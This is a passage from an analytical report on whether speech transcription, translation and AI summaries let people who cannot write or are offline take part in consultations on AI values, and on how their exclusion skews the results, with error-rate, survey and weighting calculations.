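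An organiser could have a synthetic voice read out each message to hide the speaker's voice from other callers. This would also remove the speaker's tone, which Hirmer and colleagues count among the information that transcripts lose. If a woman's relatives are in the room while she records, they would still hear her answer, whereas she could type it without being overheard.

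## Do transcription, translation and AI summaries narrow the gap?

An AI developer can do little with thousands of voice messages until they are in text that analysts can search and compare. Suppose a woman who cannot write leaves this message in her own language: "A computer turned down my mother's loan, and nobody could tell her why. AI should not decide who gets a loan from the bank." Software can transcribe the message, translate it into English, group it with similar comments and summarise the group. This lets her contribute without writing, and the organiser doesn't have to pay people to listen to every recording. But each step can drop or change part of what she said, and she can't check the result herself because it is in written English.

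### One missing word

Researchers usually judge transcription by the word error rate:

(S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software substitutes, D the number it drops and I the number it adds. N is the number of words in the recording. The table compares two possible transcripts of the second sentence of the woman's message, which has 11 words in English.

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Her meaning |
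|---|---|---|---|
| AI should decide who gets a loan from the bank | 1 dropped | 1/11, or 9% | Reversed |
| AI should not decide who get loan from bank | 1 substituted, 2 dropped | 3/11, or 27% | Kept |

The first transcript scores three times better, although it records the opposite of her view. A low error rate across a long recording means that the software caught most of the words. It doesn't show how many opinions the software reversed, because an error in "not" counts the same as an error in "the".

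In OpenAI's 2023 grant programme, the Rappler team held more than a dozen consultations on AI between September and November, and transcribed the human-moderated ones with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software. OpenAI reported that Whisper's uneven performance made transcription difficult in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, all major languages of the Philippines. According to Rappler, some errors significantly altered what participants had said. Neither organisation gave an error rate, but the account is easier to believe because OpenAI was reporting a weakness in its own product.

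### Speech recognition in 2026

Speech recognition now works well on clear recordings of people reading aloud, but much less well on ordinary talk. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested leading systems on 690 hours of speech, most of it spontaneous conversation from recent online videos, and many of them also on an older set of recordings of people reading sentences aloud. The table gives the lowest word error rate that any system achieved.

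| Speech | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|
| Tagalog, read aloud | 6.6% |
| Tagalog, everyday | 23.7% |
| Saudi Arabic, everyday | 16.6% |
| Moroccan Arabic, everyday | 51.3% |
| English, Indian accent | 7.0% |
| English, Filipino accent | 10.8% |
| English, Scottish accent | 23.7% |
| English, older adults | 13.5% |

An organiser who tested software only on read-aloud Tagalog would expect it to get about one word in fifteen wrong, but on everyday speech it would get nearly one in four wrong. Speaking a major language does not guarantee accurate transcription either, since the best system for Scottish English made as many errors as the best one for Tagalog. No single system achieves all the figures in the table. The one that did best on everyday Tagalog got 74% of the words wrong in Moroccan Arabic, so organisers working in several languages may need several systems. Tu and colleagues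 did not test Binisaya or Hiligaynon, the other two languages that Rappler's participants spoke.

Transcription is less accurate on average for African languages. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 openly available models on 39 of these languages. The two most accurate models got about a third of the words wrong in a typical language. Whisper large-v3 got 98% wrong, so an organiser who chose it because it was familiar might have almost nothing to analyse. Some of the test recordings may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the models look more accurate than they are.

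More data helps, but error rates can stay high even with a fairly large collection. Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026), in *Nufo*, assembled 174 hours of transcribed speech in Ewe, a West African language with millions of speakers, and used it to adapt existing models. Their best model still had a word error rate of 38%.

These rates may exaggerate how much meaning is lost. The most accurate models in *PazaBench* got only about one character in ten wrong, so many of the wrong words were probably off by a letter or two. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (2026) found a similar pattern in Yoruba, a Nigerian language. The best system it tested got 79% of the words wrong but only 15% of the phonetic features that make up each sound, such as tongue position. But the system also got 37% of the tones wrong, and a change of tone can turn one Yoruba word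 into another. A more direct test would be to have Yoruba speakers read the transcripts and say which side each person was on, then compare their answers with the recordings.

People who most need to speak instead of write probably often use the languages that software recognises worst. For them, a human transcriber may still be better, at least until someone has tested the software on recordings from their community.

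### Translation

Automatic speech translation depends partly on how well software recognises the speech. Tu and colleagues had four systems translate recordings in 11 languages and regional varieties into Chinese and compared the results with human translations. One of their measures, BLEU, ranges from 0 to 100 and reflects how many short sequences of words the machine and human translations share.

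| Language | Lowest word error rate | Best BLEU score |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 9.6% | 42.3 |
| Thai | 10.8% | 31.1 |
| Saudi Arabic | 16.6% | 39.1 |
| Tagalog | 23.7% | 35.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 37.1% | 32.9 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 51.3% | 26.7 |

Translation scores mostly fall as recognition errors rise. Thai and Emirati Arabic are exceptions, and Emirati Arabic has the lowest translation score (24.6) despite a middling error rate. Like the word error rate, BLEU penalizes leaving out "not" only slightly, because the omission changes only a few of the word sequences it compares. A translation may read smoothly even where the software transcribed the speech wrongly, so an analyst who doesn't know the original language has no sign of the error.

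Translation can still bring in people who otherwise could not take part. The Conference on the Future of Europe used it to accept contributions in all 24 official EU languages, according to OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. OpenAI's ranking study, by contrast, excluded everyone who could not read English.

IDEAL, a European project running pilots in multilingual participation, hopes to let people discuss an issue with one another across languages. In *Civic technologies are on the rise. But is everyone being heard?*, written for the project, Gavrilut (2026) imagines a discussion in which participants speak Arabic, Spanish, French, German and Dari, and each follows the others in their own language. Gavrilut warns that this would give people access without necessarily giving them an equal voice. One participant may post an argument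 immediately, while another thinks it rude or risky to contradict someone in authority. This is an argument about what the pilots need to address, not a result from them, but it fits the evidence from Indian villages and American video rooms, where people who shared a language still spoke very unequally.

### Grouping and summarising

Software groups comments by converting each one into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar numbers. If the woman's "not" is missing, the software may group her message with those from people who want AI to make loan decisions. It could even put a perfect transcript in a group about poor service at banks, because half of the message is about staff who couldn't answer a question.

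Organisers can search for comments that fit badly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) does this with the local outlier factor:

average density around the comment's nearest neighbours / density around the comment itself

A comment's density is high when many similar comments lie close to it. The factor is the average density of the comment's neighbours divided by its own, so if the neighbours average 0.6 and the comment's density is 0.3, the factor is 2. A typical comment scores about 1, so this one is unusual, and someone could read it in full before the software summarises the rest.

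The same study has the most direct evidence on whose views summaries preserve. The researchers collected 1,000 written opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. They had 18 language models summarise the opinions, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person's opinion. They defined minority views in two ways, as opinions whose writers believed most Americans disagreed with them and as opinions that the outlier method flagged.

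Minority views generally scored lower under both definitions. For people who considered themselves a minority, the gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. For views that software flagged as minority views, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The gap was at most 0.002 for people picked at random, so the smaller size of the minority groups does not explain the result.

The researchers compressed their ratings so that one point on an ordinary five-point scale equals 0.125. The largest gap, 0.08, is therefore about two thirds of a point, and the average gaps for flagged views are about a quarter to a third of a point. Summaries seem to represent these people somewhat less well, but not to leave them out altogether.

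The two definitions identified groups that overlapped by less than 10%. People who considered themselves a minority often held fairly common views but expressed them with less confidence or clarity, using phrases such as "I'm not sure". The flagged views included unusual arguments, and some came from people who supported a common position with a personal story. This is some evidence that hesitant and narrative contributions are at a disadvantage, but the study did not score stories separately or compare good and bad grammar, and all its participants could write.

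There is also some doubt about the scores, because they came from a small model that the researchers trained on human ratings to avoid paying people to rate every summary. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's own, which is far from perfect agreement but clearly better than the roughly 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in that comparison. The small model might also give a vague opinion a low score whatever the summary contains, which would look like a fault in the summary. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) says that AI judges also tend to reward fluent, generic text, and that standard measures of summaries are less reliable outside English.

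The summarising models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be fairer. Organisers of a large consultation should still not assume that a model makes good use of every opinion it receives, because average scores rose with the number of opinions only up to about 100 and then levelled off.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that language models can summarise thousands of contributions at little extra cost per person, but concedes that the summaries often under-represent minority views. One remedy is to link each line of a summary to the comments behind it. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck, who helps train public servants to consult citizens, calls for this kind of traceability and for people to be able to contest how a summary represents them. Someone who cannot read would need the summary read aloud in her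 own language and an easy way to object to it.

### Arguments and stories

What a summary leaves out also depends on what organisers tell the software to look for. *Assessing the State of Research on Online Deliberation* (Bruns, 2025) reports on a talk by Dennis Frieß, whose team reviewed 171 articles on AI and deliberation from 2022 and earlier. More than half dealt with rationality, mostly through argument mining, in which software picks claims and reasons out of a text. Few dealt with equality or with whether participants respond to one another. Frieß warned that tools focused on formal arguments can favour people who argue from facts and shut out those who tell stories.

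In the message about the loan, argument mining should easily find the claim that AI should not make the decision. The story about the mother is the reason for that claim, but no word like "because" connects the two, so software could treat the story as background. The summary would then record an objection to AI lending but leave out that nobody at the bank could explain the refusal.

Shortall, Itten and colleagues (2021) note in *Reason Against the Machine* that platforms for mapping arguments can help people find their way through a large debate, but participants may need training or supervision to use them.

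These reviews largely predate the general-purpose language models that organisers now use. Organisers can tell these models to collect experiences as well as claims, so summaries no longer have to leave out people's stories. But an organiser who asks only for "the main arguments" may still get a summary that omits them.

### Help with wording

Defenders of AI tools reply that the same technology can help people express themselves. The OECD suggests that help with drafting could make participation more equal, for example by reducing self-censorship. It also warns that AI should not replace people's own creativity and range of opinions, or take away their control over what they contribute.

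The OECD presents no test of whether drafting help changes what people mean, but it could. One participant in the summary study wrote, in part, "I'm not sure if the tariff policy will have a positive or negative impact". An assistant might turn this into a call for the government to delay tariffs until it has better data. That version is clearer, and a summary might represent it better, but the participant expressed doubt and did not make a demand. The summary could then score higher even though it reflects the participant's opinion less accurately.

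Asking people to approve the new wording would catch some mistakes but might miss others, because someone who lacks confidence in writing may accept a version that sounds more educated than their own. A stronger test would record each person's position before they get any help. People who had not seen that record could then judge the writer's position from the finished text, and the organiser could count the mismatches. Comparing that count with the count for people who wrote without help would show how many mismatches the assistant had caused.

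Help with reading carries less of this risk. Swindon Borough Council in England built a tool that converts official documents into Easy Read, a simplified format for people with learning disabilities. Mistakes in the conversion could still mislead readers about the issue, but the council can check one document before anyone uses it, whereas a drafting assistant produces a different text for every participant.

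### Fifty cases, and what they measured

The OECD chapter is part of a review by the OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, of 50 uses of AI in public participation from 22 countries. The review sorts these uses into nine types, including translation, transcription, moderation and "sense-making" (analysing large numbers of comments). Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) lists sense-making, chatbots that answer questions and automatic translation as the most widespread, but not transcription, which does the most for people who do not write.

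Some organisers have used automatic transcription, though. In 2019 the Swiss city of Lugano collected about 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles with a tool that transcribed spoken contributions. At a Belgian citizens' panel on AI in 2023, facilitators recorded the discussions and used software to transcribe them, which saved time and made the records more accurate.

Several of the reported benefits are savings for the organiser. In Cambridge, England, council staff estimated that an AI tool had halved the time they needed to analyse residents' comments. That could help residents indirectly if the council used the time to visit people who hadn't responded, but analysing the same comments faster does not bring in anyone new. The OECD found its cases through desk research and says the findings do not generalise to other uses of AI in participation. The Bertelsmann Stiftung lists new forms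 of digital exclusion among the risks.

### Minutes of India's village meetings

India uses automatic transcription and summaries for spoken deliberation on a far larger scale. In August 2025 its government launched SabhaSaar, which drafts minutes from recordings of gram sabhas and other village council meetings. The government's Press Information Bureau says that minutes had been slow to prepare and often inconsistent, and that the tool works in 14 Indian languages. Officials encouraged all 1,194 village councils in the state of Tripura to use it for special assemblies on 15 August, according to Construction World's *AI Tool SabhaSaar Adopted By Over 92,000 Gram Panchayats*. By February 2026 more than 111,000 councils had adopted it, according to Namma KPSC's *SABHASAAR* (2026), a briefing for exam candidates, though they may not use it at every meeting.

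Better minutes could help villagers who cannot read. New Kerala's *AI Transforms Gram Sabhas* reports long-standing complaints about poor records of village meetings. If the minutes include a promise to repair a road, a neighbour can read it out at the next meeting and ask what happened. But villagers still depend on local officials to upload the recordings, according to Vajiram and Ravi's *SabhaSaar Initiative*.

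The Press Information Bureau says in a second document that the tool ensures "timely and unbiased records". Its minutes can still favour some speakers, even though software has no personal stake in a village dispute. SabhaSaar identifies key decisions and action points, according to The Week's *AI boost for panchayats New tool to auto-record minutes of meeting launched* (2025). When women at Marudur complained about snakes in the unlit streets, the president answered with figures about water pipes. Minutes that focus on decisions might omit the streetlights because nobody decided anything about them.

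*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that AI summaries of debates may also under-represent speakers because of where they come in the order, regardless of what they say. The test with American opinions found no meaningful effect of order, but it used separate written comments rather than turns in a long discussion.

The government could check for such bias. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) proposes a measure called the "missed turn", which identifies parts of a conversation that a summary leaves out. Suppose men speak 90 times at a village meeting and women 10 times, and the minutes reflect 45 of the men's turns and 2 of the women's. The minutes would then cover 47% of all turns, but 50% of the men's and only 20% of the women's. Anyone testing SabhaSaar would therefore need to count missed turns separately for women, Dalits and other groups who already speak less.

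### Does AI facilitation put people off?

Even accurate tools would be of limited use if they put people off taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested this possibility with 1,850 German adults from an online survey panel. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Each respondent read about six tasks in an online discussion, such as summarising contributions, translating or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to people, then asked how interested the respondent would be in taking part.

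When people performed the task, 47.4% of answers were on the willing side of the scale, compared with 40.0% when AI did. Respondents also expected AI to make the discussion worse, with 47.5% of answers rating its quality above the midpoint, against 56.9% for human facilitation. Of the 761 respondents who had shown little interest in at least one AI version, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13% said they preferred dealing with people. (An OpenAI model sorted their answers.)

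AI lowered average willingness by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. The table shows how this effect differed for respondents who scored one point higher on a given attitude.

| One point higher on | Change in the effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Belief that AI brings risks to society | −0.13 |
| Belief that AI brings benefits to society | +0.07 |
| Belief that AI can have human traits, such as humour or morals | +0.10 |
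| Own use of AI | +0.03 |
| General views about technology in daily life | No clear change |

For someone two points above average on risk and average on everything else, the effect is about −0.30 − 2 × 0.13, or −0.56. For someone two points below average, it is about −0.04, so AI makes almost no difference.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide", which follows attitudes to AI rather than education or social background. Their evidence for ruling out education and social background is weaker. Education had no clear effect on general willingness to take part, but they registered no hypothesis about whether education changes the effect of AI. Everyone in the sample was online and could read the descriptions. People who cannot write might mind AI less if it gave them their only chance to contribute, or more if they had never used it.

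The respondents were also judging AI they had not tried. The OECD reports that in an experiment with 5,734 people in the UK, Google DeepMind's AI mediator improved the clarity and perceived fairness of group statements. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that much research of this kind requires or pays people to take part, so it cannot show who would have stayed away. Rappler's experience is closer to their result. It tried human moderators and a chat room moderated by ChatGPT, and participants found the human-led discussions more engaging, meaningful and trustworthy.

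On most topics, a drop of seven percentage points might be worth accepting to reach people who cannot write. It is harder to accept in a consultation about AI, because AI facilitation puts off people who think AI is dangerous more than anyone else. Using AI only behind the scenes would not necessarily avoid this, since the German respondents were also less willing to take part when AI would summarise contributions or combine opinions.

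## Does leaving these people out change the values collected?

Participants can differ in background from the people a platform leaves out, but still want the same things. If graduates and early school leavers both think an AI system should admit its mistakes, a panel of graduates gives the right answer on that point. When a platform leaves people out, its estimate of support for a principle is wrong by:

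e × (p − x)

The error in measured support is e(p − x), where e is the share of the population that the platform leaves out, p is the share of participants who support the principle, and x is the share of excluded people who would support it. For example, if a platform leaves out 30% of people, and 80% of participants support a principle compared with 60% of excluded people, the error is 0.3 × 20, or 6 percentage points. True support is therefore 74%. If excluded people would support the principle at the same rate as participants, the error is zero, even if the two groups differ in schooling or income.

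Organisers can estimate e from official figures, but they can't learn x from the participants' answers. For example, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports an online survey about AI in which 30% of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI. Their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's, which is some reassurance that occupation did not skew the results. But the survey was only in English and could not reach rural people with limited access to technology, so we can't tell from it whether those people would have answered similarly.

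### Do the excluded think differently about AI?

OpenAI reported that some of its grant teams found more optimism about AI among people recruited online, and that this optimism went with more support and enthusiasm for how AI models behave in general. A developer that recruits online may therefore get more favorable opinions of its model than the whole public would give. OpenAI did not say how large the difference was or whom the teams had compared, and opinion has since shifted. In June 2026, 52% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

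A much larger survey, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), did reach people without internet access. Its pollster, Gallup, asked 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years.

| Answer | With internet access | Without internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly help | 44% | 28% |
| Mostly harm | 26% | 32% |
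| No opinion | 22% | 23% |
| Don't know, or refused | 5% | 15% |

People with access were more likely to expect help than harm, while those without were slightly more likely to expect harm. The survey predates ChatGPT and described AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own, so respondents may not have had chatbots in mind.

Part of the gap may also reflect where people live. In Eastern Asia, 57% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 22% in Eastern Africa, where far fewer people are online. Suppose two countries with equal populations have those levels of optimism, and that within each country people with and without internet access are equally optimistic. If 90% of people in the first country and 30% in the second have access, then 48% of everyone with access will be optimistic, compared with 26% of everyone without. A developer could correct for a gap like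 that by recruiting from each country in proportion to its population, even if all the recruits were online.

Comparisons within countries are therefore more useful. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in many of the 25 countries studied, people who were online less often were more worried than those who were online almost constantly. In Greece, where the gap was particularly large, 52% of the first group and 20% of the second were more concerned than excited. But the first group includes people who go online several times a day, so this is not a comparison with people who are offline. Age may also explain much of the gap, since 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35.

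Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made a more direct comparison in *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024). Researchers surveyed 4,947 adults online and phoned another 200 who had very little to do with digital technology.

| Expected effect of AI | Online sample | Phone sample |
|---|---|---|
| On society: positive | 43% | 43% |
| On society: negative | 33% | 34% |
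| On me personally: positive | 39% | 17% |
| On me personally: negative | 29% | 51% |

The two groups gave almost the same answers about society but very different ones about themselves. An organiser who asked only about society would have concluded that the online sample was good enough.

Only 77 people in the phone sample answered these questions, all of whom had heard of AI, so the margin of error is about 11 points for the 43% and 8 points for the 17%. The 22-point gap on the personal question is too large to be chance, but the groups could still differ moderately on the society question, even though their results matched. Two years earlier, 64% of the phone sample had expected a positive effect on society, so its opinions on that question are not very stable. Some people may also give an interviewer different answers than they would give on a web page.

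The phone sample also trusted different institutions. Only 42% trusted academic researchers to act in their interest, compared with 76% online. If a developer asked the public who should check AI systems, an online sample might recommend university experts whom most digitally disengaged people do not trust.

### A vote that came out the same

The best evidence that exclusion may not matter comes from Brazil. In June 2014, the state of Rio Grande do Sul let residents vote online or in person on part of its budget. *Does online voting change the outcome?* (Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg, 2017) compared the two groups' choices using the official results rather than people's memories of how they had voted.

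The state had 28 voting regions, each with its own ballot. Each ballot listed 10 to 20 local projects, such as a hospital or police equipment, and voters could choose up to four of them, plus up to two broader priorities. About 1.06 million people voted in person and 256,000 online. Together they made up 15% of the voting-age population.

Mellon and colleagues ran exit polls in the state capital, Porto Alegre, to compare the voters' backgrounds. Other things equal, voters with an undergraduate degree were 20 percentage points more likely to vote online than those with no formal education, and voters with a postgraduate degree were 39 points more likely. Online voters were also younger and more often male. In a separate automated phone poll, about a third of in-person voters said they rarely or never used the internet, so the in-person vote included many people whom a website would have missed.

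Even so, the two groups chose much the same projects. Across 440 proposals, a project's share of the in-person vote explained 84% of the variation in its share of the online vote. Online voters were about as likely as in-person voters to back the 44 projects that clearly redistributed money to poorer people, such as low-income housing. The estimated difference was 0.14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about one point. But with around 16 projects on a ballot, the average project got only about 6% of the votes, so a drop in support within that margin could still be noticeable.

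Mellon and colleagues consider several explanations for the match. Few of the projects were ideological, and public meetings had drawn up the ballots, which may have removed the most divisive ideas. Voters may also have been thinking of the common good. They think the most plausible explanation is that voters knew little about the projects. In both groups, projects did better if they came earlier on the ballot or had longer descriptions. Moving a project from first place to twentieth lowered its share of the online vote by about 1.5 points, a quarter of an average project's support.

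If that explanation is right, the result is less reassuring, because two groups that both favour the top of a list will agree with each other even if their values differ. Both formats also used the same written list as the ballot, so the study tested the effect of going online more than the effect of having to read.

The result applies best to the part of a consultation in which people vote on a fixed list, as in Rio Grande do Sul, where local meetings had already supplied the options. It has less bearing on open questions such as "How should an AI system behave?", where participants supply the options themselves. People may also agree that a town needs a hospital but disagree about a technology that some of them use every day and others have never tried.

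### Why weighting cannot replace missing people

When researchers correct a skewed sample by weighting, the weight for each member of a group is:

group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

If early school leavers are half the population but a quarter of the sample, each of them gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.25, or 2. If the sample includes none, there are no answers to multiply, and the formula divides by zero.

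Organisers then have to let similar participants stand in for the missing people, who may think differently. In the World Risk Poll, 34% of all people with primary education or less expected AI to mostly help, but the figure was 43% among those who had internet access. An organiser who surveyed only people with access and then weighted by education would give people with little schooling their correct share of the total, but would overstate their optimism by nine points. (Differences between countries may again explain part of this.)

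A sample described as representative can still leave out people who are offline. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, used quotas to match its samples to each country's internet-using adults, and the match was close.

Weighting by background also misses differences in attitude. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch set quotas for age, gender, region and education, and still found that Germans who saw AI as risky were more reluctant than others to join a discussion run by AI. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combines humans and AI. Those likely to join had more positive attitudes to AI (3.63 on average) than those unlikely to join (3.13). The two groups had similar levels of education, so weighting by education would not have corrected the difference.

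An organiser could instead ask participants an attitude question from a survey with better coverage, then weight their responses to match the survey's results. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, for example, draws on telephone and face-to-face interviews as well as online ones. If half the public but only a quarter of participants are mainly concerned about AI, each concerned participant would count twice. This would help correct for people who stay away because they distrust AI, but it would help less with people who cannot read, because their reasons for worrying may differ from those of participants who can.

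### How wrong could the result be?

Even without knowing what the excluded think, an organiser can work out the lowest and highest possible support for a principle. Support is lowest if none of the excluded agree and highest if all of them do:

lowest = (1 − e) × p

highest = (1 − e) × p + e

If a platform leaves out 30% of people and 80% of participants back a principle, support across the whole population could be anywhere from 56% (0.7 × 80%) to 86% (56% + 30%). The table gives the range for other levels of exclusion, assuming 80% support among participants.

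| Share of people left out | Lowest possible support | Highest possible support |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 74% | 81% |
| 30% | 56% | 86% |
| 40% | 48% | 88% |
| 80% | 16% | 96% |

The result is fairly safe in the first row, which matches the 7% of adults in OECD countries who were offline in 2023. With 40% left out, a majority is no longer certain, because the lowest possible support falls to exactly half when 37.5% are left out. Recruiting more participants of the same kind does not narrow the range of possible support, because its width always equals the share of people left out.

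These are extreme cases. If four in five participants support a principle and 40% of people are left out, true support falls below half only if fewer than one in twenty of those excluded back it. The surveys suggest smaller differences. If 30% are excluded and their support is 16 points lower, like the optimism gap in the World Risk Poll, true support is about 75%. With a gap of 22 points, like the British gap on personal effects, it is about 73%. Neither survey covered principles for AI systems, so these figures are a rough guide, but they suggest exclusion would seldom overturn a large majority.

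Smaller errors matter when a principle needs more than a majority, as in Anthropic's public consultation, which scored each statement by multiplying the agreement rates of its two groups of voters. If 86% of each group agreed with a statement, it would score 0.74, just above the cut-off of 0.723. If including the people left out lowered agreement to 81% in each group, the score would fall to 0.66 and the statement would drop off the list.

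The range is widest for global consultations in a single language. OpenAI compared its 2025 participants' rankings of chatbot answers with those of a reasoning model following the company's Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. If four fifths of the world's people could not meet the English requirement, the same formulas show that the worldwide average could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. OpenAI also used the disagreements to find possible changes to the Model Spec, so it loses the most by excluding people who would have disagreed.

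### Lost votes and lost statements

The formulas describe lost votes on principles that someone has already written down. A platform can also lose statements, and no one can vote on or weight an idea that nobody submitted. For example, a woman who shares a phone with her husband's family might say that an AI system should not show one user what another has asked. People who have always had their own phones may never think of this. If she is left out, the idea may be missing from the results rather than recorded as unpopular.

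Lost statements are harder to detect than lost votes but may be cheaper to recover. Correcting the votes takes enough excluded people to estimate their support, while recovering a statement takes only one person who mentions it. If a share q of people would raise an idea, the chance that at least one of n people does so is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one in ten people without internet access would raise the point about shared phones, thirty interviews would have a 96% chance of catching it. For an idea that only one in a hundred would raise, thirty interviews would have a 26% chance and three hundred would have a 95% chance. The organiser could put the ideas from the interviews to the online participants, whose votes would at least show whether those ideas had wider support.

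Participants can sometimes supply the missing ideas, as activists do when they report a labourer's complaint to CGNet Swara. But other participants also need to see those ideas. In its ranking study, OpenAI had only the participant who added a criterion rate it, so the study could not measure how much support even a widely shared concern had.

### Is exclusion wrong if the result is right?

Some people think accurate results are enough. On this view, value elicitation is a kind of measurement, and a developer that consults 1,000 people has to leave out almost everyone anyway. Leaving someone out of an opinion poll doesn't wrong them. If a cheap online sample gives the same results as an expensive one with home visits, the developer would do better to spend the savings on making the model follow those results.

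Others think excluding people is wrong in itself. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that democratic deliberation is meant to give participants voice and recognition as well as find solutions. A government that barred people who cannot read from voting would wrong them even if every election came out the same. The comparison with an opinion poll is also incomplete, because a random sample gives everyone an equal chance of selection, whereas someone who cannot read has no chance of joining a written consultation.

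If a developer could predict the excluded people's answers perfectly, someone who cares only about accuracy would see no reason to ask them, but someone who cares about voice would still object because those people would have had no chance to speak, hear other people's reasons or change their minds.

Which view fits better depends partly on what the developer claims. A company that uses a survey privately to improve its product is measuring demand and can reasonably focus on its customers. But OpenAI says a key goal of its public input work is to increase the legitimacy of how it shapes its models' behaviour, and Anthropic's researchers called their consultation a step towards a fair procedure. Both claims are about who had a say, so accurate results alone cannot support them.

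Participation can also have practical benefits even when it doesn't change the result. Mellon and colleagues suggest that officials may be more likely to carry out a decision that many people took part in, and that taking part may teach people about public issues.

In practice, the argument from accuracy also requires asking some of the people left out, because a developer can't otherwise know that its online results match their views. British researchers discovered the gap over AI's personal effects only because they contacted people by phone.
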